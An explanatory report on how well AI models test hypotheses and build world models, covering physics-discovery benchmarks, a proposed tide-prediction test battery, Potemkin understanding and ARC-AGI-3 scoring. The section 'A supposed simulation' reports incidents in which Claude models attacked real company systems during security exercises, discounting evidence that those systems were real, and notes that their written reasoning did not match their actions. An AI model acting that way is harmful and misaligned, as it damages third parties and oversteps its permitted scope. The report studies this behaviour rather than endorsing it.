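| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
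| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 predicted best, with about a fifth of Opus 4.7's error, but Opus 4.7 passed 11 worlds to GPT-5.5's 8. That difference could be chance, and so could the difference between their explanation scores, which is smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

The better evidence for a difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 comes from varying the number of rounds. With two, four or eight rounds, GPT-5.5 gave better explanations and predictions than Opus 4.7. However, its explanations stopped improving significantly after four rounds, even as its prediction error kept falling. Opus 4.7 improved on both measures up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it, while Opus 4.7 more readily changes its basic explanation.

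Both models also did better with experiments they had chosen than with random ones. The open-weight models hardly benefited from choosing, so they were probably not designing experiments to answer particular questions.

### Two attempts at the same world

Two of Opus 4.7's attempts at the world with the switching force show how much the choice of experiment matters. The force is proportional to cos(πt/2), where t is the time since the start. At t = 0.1 it is 98.8% of its original value. At t = 1 it is zero, and at t = 2 it is as strong as at the start but pushes in the opposite direction.

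In the successful attempt, the model noticed after its first experiment that the particles' velocities were going up and down. It then measured them over much longer times and found the cycle. In the failed attempt, the model guessed from the particles' early motion that the force was constant in time and proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between the particles. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, where its guess was almost exactly right. It submitted the wrong law after five of its 16 rounds.

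The short experiments resemble the sets of even numbers in Wason's task, because the wrong law and the right one predict the same result. But this hypothesis was too broad rather than too narrow, since it applied a law for early times to all times. To refute it with a positive test, the model only had to predict where a particle would be at t = 2 and check. An experiment is useful when plausible rival laws predict different outcomes, whatever the current favourite predicts.

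### Contradictions explained away

Sometimes the models had the decisive evidence and dismissed it. In the world with invisible particles, Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could cause, but attributed it to noise and chaotic close encounters. In a world with three hidden types of particle, it twice worked out from the data that different particles pulled with different strengths, then discarded this as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern). For the same world, GPT-5.5 proposed four laws in a row that fitted about equally badly, and still didn't try a different kind of law.

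Dismissing an odd result is sometimes reasonable, since the measurements contained noise and a model that changed its theory after every strange number would never settle on one. But the models could have repeated the measurement. Opus 4.7 was capable of planning this, since it planned to average over repeated runs when Wiemann and colleagues raised the noise to 50% in another world.

An appendix examines every failed run by the two strongest models on the 11 public worlds. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 35 of 55 runs (64%) and Opus 4.7 in 25 (45%), the reverse of their order in the main result. But the appendix counts a run as a success if its prediction error is low enough, regardless of the explanation, and it counts each run separately instead of taking the best of five. The figures therefore confirm that GPT-5.5 was better at prediction and don't contradict the main result.

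Opus 4.7 read the records of the failed runs and assigned each one a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program went wrong when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments could not separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Program did not match the explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
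| Ignored warning signs from the fitting program | 2 | 2 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

Some form of poor testing accounts for 17 of Opus 4.7's 30 failures but only three of GPT-5.5's 20. This seems at odds with the suggestion that GPT-5.5 is the one that fails to revise its ideas, perhaps partly because the categories overlap. A model that never considers the right kind of law may still have had plenty of evidence against the wrong one, since testing can show that a theory is missing something without showing what. For example, no run by either model proposed invisible particles.

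The explanation scores may also be too low when a model describes the right law in unexpected terms. One world uses a modified equation for gravity in which a number α sets how quickly the force weakens with distance. In two dimensions, the force is proportional to 1/r^(3 − 2α). Qwen3.5 proposed an ordinary inverse-square law for this world, and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge gave it only 5 out of 10 because it had not recognised the modified equation. But if α is one half, that equation gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The constant in Qwen3.5's law was 0.170, so it had probably found the right law.

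### Calculation and research in late 2026

Newer models are extremely good at physics problems that someone else has defined. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. In October 2026, they reported that GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run programs, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and 46 right without web access.

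One of these problems requires the solver to find a paper that treats a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program to solve them. This takes great skill, and the solver has to catch mistakes along the way, but the theory and the quantity to calculate are fixed from the start. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach this stage only after building a theory, asking a good question about it and turning the question into a calculation. They do not take the result as proof of all-round research ability.

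Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on less clearly defined work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task.

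Two of the November findings concern assumption testing. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that overrates its own draft is less likely to look for flaws in it. But this evidence is indirect, because a weak first attempt can come from poor taste or missing context as well as from an untested assumption.

There is also some evidence that AI systems do test their assumptions. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out by trial and error. It would be hard to do this well without dropping wrong guesses. But the games respond to every move at once, so a false idea soon causes trouble, whereas a research plan can rest on a false assumption for months before anything goes wrong.

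### A supposed simulation

Testing an assumption is harder when the answer might require giving up a task. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They saw plenty of evidence that they were online and tended to discount it.

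One of them, an internal research model, did test the assumption. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a complete copy. Hardly any observation could refute this idea, because a good enough copy would look just like the original. The model eventually abandoned the idea anyway and stopped its attack. That may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when the researchers reran it from earlier points.

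Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned that assumption.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers took individual results that Claude Mythos 5 had seen during its incident and showed each one to a fresh copy of the model without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but was less likely to do so in the middle of a task when the correct interpretation would have ended that task.

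But a false belief may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but later said it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based only on what they wrote. For the same reason, a trace in which an agent says it has changed its mind is weak evidence unless its actions change too.

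### Ability, training or prompting?

Strong models seem to have much of the ability to test their assumptions, but they use it unreliably. Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly in isolation, and Opus 4.7 found the hidden particle types before rejecting them. Weaker models often lack the ability. It can also improve a lot from one version to the next. GPT-5.4 passed a world in DiscoverPhysics in about 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 22%.

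Prompting can at least make models record their hypotheses and revisions. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) asked GPT-5.5 open questions about which crystal structures a simulation would favour, and why. When an ordinary agent made and revised plans, 83% of its recorded steps were tests and none updated a stated belief. They then required the agent to register each hypothesis with a probability, and to attach evidence whenever it changed that probability. The agent could declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below.

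With these rules, the agent made an update after new evidence 78% of the time. It also rejected plausible ideas. On one question, it lowered the probability of a textbook explanation from 0.50 to 0.14 after testing, then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. However, an agent that has to record its updates will record more of them, and the ordinary agent may have made updates without recording them. There were also only three runs of each kind.

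Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported, which recalls Wason's volunteers. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right about all these hypotheses, or may not have tested them severely enough.

Ríos-García and colleagues are more pessimistic about such methods. In their statistical analysis, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the scaffold (the software that prompts a model and runs its tools) accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the agent called its tools. Neither required the agent to keep track of its hypotheses, so the small effect is weak evidence about whether a stricter procedure would help.

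When agents were given the opening steps of an earlier successful run, one or two steps were enough to help on tasks with a known procedure. On tasks that required hypotheses or long searches, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Seeing the first experiments from another run apparently doesn't help an agent much if it doesn't know what to conclude from them.

Training is the hardest of the three explanations to test from outside the companies. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, blame the scientific literature in models' training data, which rarely includes failed experiments or abandoned ideas. They argue that a model trained only on successes cannot learn when to give up on a hypothesis. They add that training on people's preferences pushes models towards familiar answers, and report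 that 12 leading models proposed similar hypotheses when given the same scientific problems. Models trained on the same papers might do this even without preference training.

The argument about failures is plausible for pretraining but less so for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many failed attempts of its own. The problem there may be the rewards. If a model's first hypothesis is right on 95% of its training problems, testing it can raise the success rate by at most five percentage points, and the model may learn not to test its hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues want developers to train the reasoning process directly instead of only rewarding results. That might work, but it could also teach models to write about testing without acting on what they find.

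Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, even with access to its own training data. The bias did not increase during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. More training aimed at good behaviour reduced the bias on a separate test.

Anthropic's newer models also did better when researchers recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after saying that they were in a simulation. This time they were right, so the experiment can't show whether they would notice if they were wrong.

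## How to design tests that separate narrow competence from integrated understanding

A test can detect an ability only if systems that have it would respond differently from systems that lack it.

Suppose a system predicts the tide at one harbour, Port Alder, where the height of the water in metres is

height = mean level + 1.4 cos(2πt/12.42 − a) + 0.5 cos(2πt/12 − b)

Here t is the time in hours, and a and b are fixed numbers that set the timing. The Moon causes the first wave and the Sun causes the second. Real forecasts include many more terms. At spring tide the two peaks coincide and high water is 1.9 metres above the mean. About a week later, at neap tide, the waves partly cancel and high water is 0.9 metres above the mean.

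Two different systems could each predict 99% of these high tides to within 10 centimetres. The heuristic system searches decades of readings for the fortnight most like the past two weeks and copies what came next. The integrated system represents the two waves and what causes them, and has the other three abilities. Both can answer written questions, but the heuristic system does so by repeating what texts about tides usually say.

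### Five tests for a tide predictor

The first test uses a new harbour. Each system gets 15 days of readings from it, enough to include a spring tide and a neap tide, and has to predict the next month. A good choice is a harbour where the Moon's wave is 1.0 metre high and the Sun's is 0.9. Its spring tides reach 1.9 metres, as at Port Alder, but its neap tides reach only 0.1, and no fortnight at Port Alder looks like that. A neighbouring harbour would be too easy, because the heuristic system could find a similar fortnight in its old records and shift the times. A pass shows that the system can keep the periods of the two waves, which the harbours share, and estimate the rest from the new readings. A system with a good world model could still fail if the readings were too noisy, so the testers can give the same readings to a standard tide-fitting program and drop any harbour where that program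 fails too.

Next, the testers change the Moon. If they ask only whether a heavier Moon would raise the tides, anyone can guess the answer. Asking for heights is better:

| Situation | High water at spring tide | High water at neap tide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's Moon | 1.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Moon with twice the mass, correct answer | 3.3 m | 2.3 m |
| Moon with twice the mass, doubling everything | 3.8 m | 1.8 m |

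Only the Moon's wave doubles, so a system that has merely linked "more Moon" with "more tide" will get both heights wrong. A pass shows that the system represents the Moon's contribution separately. But the Moon's mass never changes in the records, so a system could have an excellent model of the harbour without knowing how mass affects the tide. The testers should tell every system that the pull is proportional to mass. They should also use several invented moons, in case a textbook contains this exact problem.

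In the third test, the system has to predict the current at the harbour mouth, which requires combining knowledge of tides and of how water flows. Suppose the harbour covers 2 square kilometres and its mouth has a cross-section of 500 square metres. Halfway up a spring tide, the water rises about a metre per hour, so it has to flow in at about 1.1 metres per second. At high water the level stops changing and the current stops too. Many texts mention this pause, so a system could recall it without combining anything. The speed through an invented mouth is harder to fake, and it should double when the testers halve the cross-section. A system may also fail because it cannot do one of the parts, so the testers should check separately that it can predict the tide and work out the flow into, say, a bathtub. They should count a failure against integration only if it can do both.

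For self-modelling, the testers ask in which season the system will make its largest errors. "Winter" is a good guess for any tide predictor, because winter storms push water around. To remove this shortcut, they train four copies of each system, each with corrupted readings from a different season, and confirm that each copy does worst in that season. A system that always answers "winter" will be right for one copy in four. As with language models, the testers can also check by asking the same question about tide predictors in general. A system with self-knowledge might still give a stock answer out of habit, so the testers can instead ask for an expected error for each tide and see which season has the largest expected errors.

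Finally, the gauge starts to read 30 centimetres too high. A fall in air pressure could produce the same readings, because the sea rises by about a centimetre for each hectopascal that the pressure drops. The system can ask for a barometer reading or a second gauge. In half the trials, the gauge should be right and the sea really higher, because otherwise a system that always reports a faulty gauge would get a perfect score. A pass then shows that the system uses evidence to choose between explanations. A system told to predict the gauge's readings is right to follow a faulty gauge, so the testers must say that they want the height of the sea. They can also run the test with and without a hint that gauges sometimes fail. A system that succeeds only with the hint can check whether the gauge is accurate but doesn't do so unprompted.

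### What a right answer is worth

Here are invented scores for the two systems, as percentages of questions answered correctly. The easy versions still have the shortcuts in them.

| Test | Easy version, heuristic | Easy version, integrated | Controlled version, heuristic | Controlled version, integrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New harbour | 94 | 96 | 38 | 91 |
| Heavier Moon | 100 | 100 | 4 | 88 |
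| Current at the mouth | 90 | 93 | 22 | 85 |
| Season of largest errors | 95 | 95 | 25 | 70 |
| Faulty gauge | 100 | 92 | 50 | 90 |

All five controlled versions separate the systems, but none of the easy versions does so usefully, and the heuristic system even does better on the easy version of the faulty gauge.

The value of a right answer depends on how much more often a system with the ability gives it:

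odds after the answer = odds before × P(right | ability) / P(right | no ability)

If a tester initially thinks the two kinds of system are equally likely, one right answer about the heavier Moon makes the integrated kind 22 times as likely as the heuristic kind (88/4). A right answer in the controlled gauge test makes it only 1.8 times as likely, because guessing succeeds half the time. Five right answers in that test would raise the odds to about 19 to 1 if the errors are independent. In the easy gauge test, five right answers would favour the heuristic system by about three to two.

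Each control affects one side of this ratio. Removing shortcuts makes a system without the ability less likely to succeed, while clear instructions and solvable questions make a system with the ability less likely to fail. The most direct way to check the whole battery is to run it on systems whose workings are already known. In this case, testers could use a program that copies old fortnights and one that computes the two waves. If the scores don't separate those two programs, testers won't learn much from running the battery on an unknown system either.

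### Leaks, prompts, baselines and pass marks

Real harbours have published tide tables, so the answers may be in a language model's training data. Invented harbours avoid this problem only until their data appear online, so the data for some of them should stay private.

Poor prompting has the opposite effect and hides an ability. The testers can check for it by including questions about Port Alder in the same format. If the system now fails at its own harbour, the problem is the format or the instructions, not transfer.

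A score also means little unless we know how well people do with the same information. If experienced harbour masters get only 60% of the current questions right, 60% is a good score for a system. People and systems should get the same readings, tools and time, and the published results should include the people who failed.

Fixed pass marks can be misleading for the same reason. The integrated system scored 91 on the new harbour and 85 on the current, so with a pass mark of 90 it would pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose experts score 95 and 87 on these tests. A fairer measure places the system between the shortcut and the experts:

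relative score = (system − shortcut) / (experts − shortcut)

This gives (91 − 38)/(95 − 38) = 0.93 for the new harbour and (85 − 22)/(87 − 22) = 0.97 for the current, so the system came slightly closer to the experts on the test it "failed". The tests should still keep separate scores, as DiscoverPhysics did for predictions and explanations, because an average can hide the complete absence of one ability.

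### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Exams for people usually lack most of these controls but often work anyway. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that they work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which a few questions can rule out. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone.

A haiku is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people make only two mistakes about this rule. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. One question is then enough to test whether a person knows the rule: is a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables a haiku? Both groups will say yes, so a person who says no must know the rule. But a system that accepts only the haiku it has memorised will also say no, and it will wrongly reject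 every new haiku. The question is therefore a keystone for people, meaning that a correct answer shows they understand the rule, but it isn't one for this system.

Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers the keystone questions about a concept correctly but still has the concept wrong. They used definitions of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology as the keystones. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to identify examples of each concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or did not fit. They counted results on these tasks only for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

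| Task | Average failure rate | Best model | Worst model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The first row shows double the actual error rate, so that guessing on a yes-or-no question, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. A score of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong about 27% of the time.

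The design is good because it scores models only on concepts they have defined correctly, so ignorance of the concept can't explain the failures. It also guards against leaks, for instance by using poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. The comparison with people is weaker because it rests on the assumption that anyone who can define a concept can use it. Many teachers would disagree, since students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and be unable to find one. Some labels are also debatable, such as experts' judgements about which psychological biases appear in Reddit posts.

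A tester can identify contradictions within a model's own answers without a human baseline or expert labels. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. The same method would work for tides. A tester could ask the system to define a neap tide and pick a date for one, then ask in a new conversation whether that date has a spring or neap tide.

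### Exploring first and learning the task later

In most tests, a system is given its task at the start and can ignore everything else. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a protocol that separates learning from testing. A player first explores an environment freely, without a goal or a score, and then gets a different task that depends on how the environment works.

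AutumnBench, a benchmark by Warrier and colleagues, tests for integrated understanding using small worlds on a grid. A player first explores a world, then has to fill in a hidden part of a recorded sequence, reach a goal, or notice when the rules have changed. A player that has learned only one of these skills will struggle with the others, whereas one good model of the world would support all three. People did better than the frontier models of 2025. Warrier and colleagues published their environments but kept some problems private to prevent leaks.

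A system may score low on such a test because it explored badly or because it failed to use what it saw. Swapping exploration records between participants would separate these causes. If the system does well with a successful person's record but badly with its own, it needs to improve its exploration more than its model-building. In the harbour example, the system could choose where and when to take readings for a month before learning whether the questions would be about heights, currents or a faulty gauge.

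### What a score on ARC-AGI-3 means

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best-known test of this kind, and its short history involves leaks, prompting, human baselines and pass marks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

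The score depends on efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the player completes it in a actions, the level score is (h/a)², capped slightly above 100%. Later levels carry more weight. A player that completed every level in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, the same as one that matched the baseline on levels carrying a quarter of the total weight and failed the rest. A model must also stop after five times the human median number of actions for a level, so it fails any level that it would need more actions to complete.

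The squared score deters trial and error. To guard against lucky solutions, the designers also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some introductory ones. But the score is not the percentage of games solved, and the low scores at launch, when no model exceeded 0.5%, exaggerated how far behind the models were.

The human baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at any game they played. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans because at least two people completed each one. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 objected that the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, and that the original paper gave no average human score.

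The published data partly address the second point, since they show that people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, but only two of 14 completed one of the hardest. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder. A score of 100% therefore means roughly matching the efficiency of a typical successful player on every game, which is well above what an average person would achieve. Some people may have run out of time or interest, since sessions lasted 90 minutes and each completed game earned only $5.

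### Leaks and special preparation

The designers had good reason to worry about leaks into training data. In a test on an earlier version of ARC, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Keeping the test questions private does not fully solve this, because a company can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. The designers therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

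Software around the model can also give it human knowledge during a test. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had developed using a few of the other games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. A high score on the public games is even weaker evidence, because the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying people's moves.

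In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%. Their software has the model write the rules of each game as a program and test the program against the moves so far. This is a good way to build a world model, but the procedure's designers deserve part of the credit. The software also replays low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and keeps the better result.

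The same applies to *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). Its agent uses an open model, keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest.

### One model, two scores

A subtler problem is that the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the standard set-up, and eight of 11 people had completed it.

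ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the later figures, which the foundation released on 4 December 2026.

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
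| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) rightly criticises headlines for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard set-up. But the title overstates the harness's effect. Keeping the reasoning only tripled Sol's score on the easier public games, to roughly 40%, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models.

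The standard score is the right one for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the other score is a fairer measure of what a model can do, because the model can remember what it was thinking a move ago, as people can. The two settings contain no hints about how to play, unlike the software built for particular games.

By that measure, the best models have passed the test. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed that it wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation, which it used to keep track of the situation and plan. This is good evidence that a current model can build a usable world model of something unfamiliar and correct it along the way. The score doesn't measure self-modelling, since nobody asks the player to predict where it will fail. The games also deliberately require no outside knowledge, so they provide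 little evidence about combining domains.

### Whether a correct model is enough

All of these tests assume that a system understands its subject, at least to some extent, if it models the subject well enough to answer new questions. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) disputes this with cases from philosophy. One is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Its chains split, join and loop so that the machine tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in the input chain and tips the first. A certain chain falls if the machine finds a divisor and otherwise stays standing.

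Suppose someone asks why a particular domino in the divisor chain never falls. A world model that tracks every domino supports the answer that its neighbour never fell, nor did the one before that. This is true, but the real explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that a model of states and transitions can be perfectly accurate and still miss the explanation. They claim only that having a world model is not the same as understanding, not that AI systems can't understand.

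An obvious response is to add "641 is prime" to the world model's states. Gupta and Pruthi object that this makes the claim that understanding requires a world model impossible to refute, because researchers could add any abstract idea to the states whenever a model seems to lack understanding. The objection is fair when researchers add states after a failure, but weaker if they decide beforehand which questions a model should be able to answer, and then check.

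The domino case also suggests two of those questions. Both test transfer, as the new harbour does. One is whether the divisor chain will fall for every even number above 2. A system that grasps the role of primes could answer at once, while a simulator can only try the even numbers one by one. The other question is which tank will fill for 641 in a machine made of water pipes that tests for primes in the same way. A system with the concept could answer without tracing the pipes, but one that knew only dominoes would have to start again.

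But perhaps a system could pass every such test and still not understand. Gupta and Pruthi quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that there is no widely agreed scientific test for whether a system really understands or only appears to. If two systems answer every question alike, explain their answers equally well and continue to do so after further training, no behavioural test could tell them apart. Their internal workings might still differ, and researchers could study that difference directly. Whether only one of the systems understands would then depend on what we mean by "understand", which no further test could settle.
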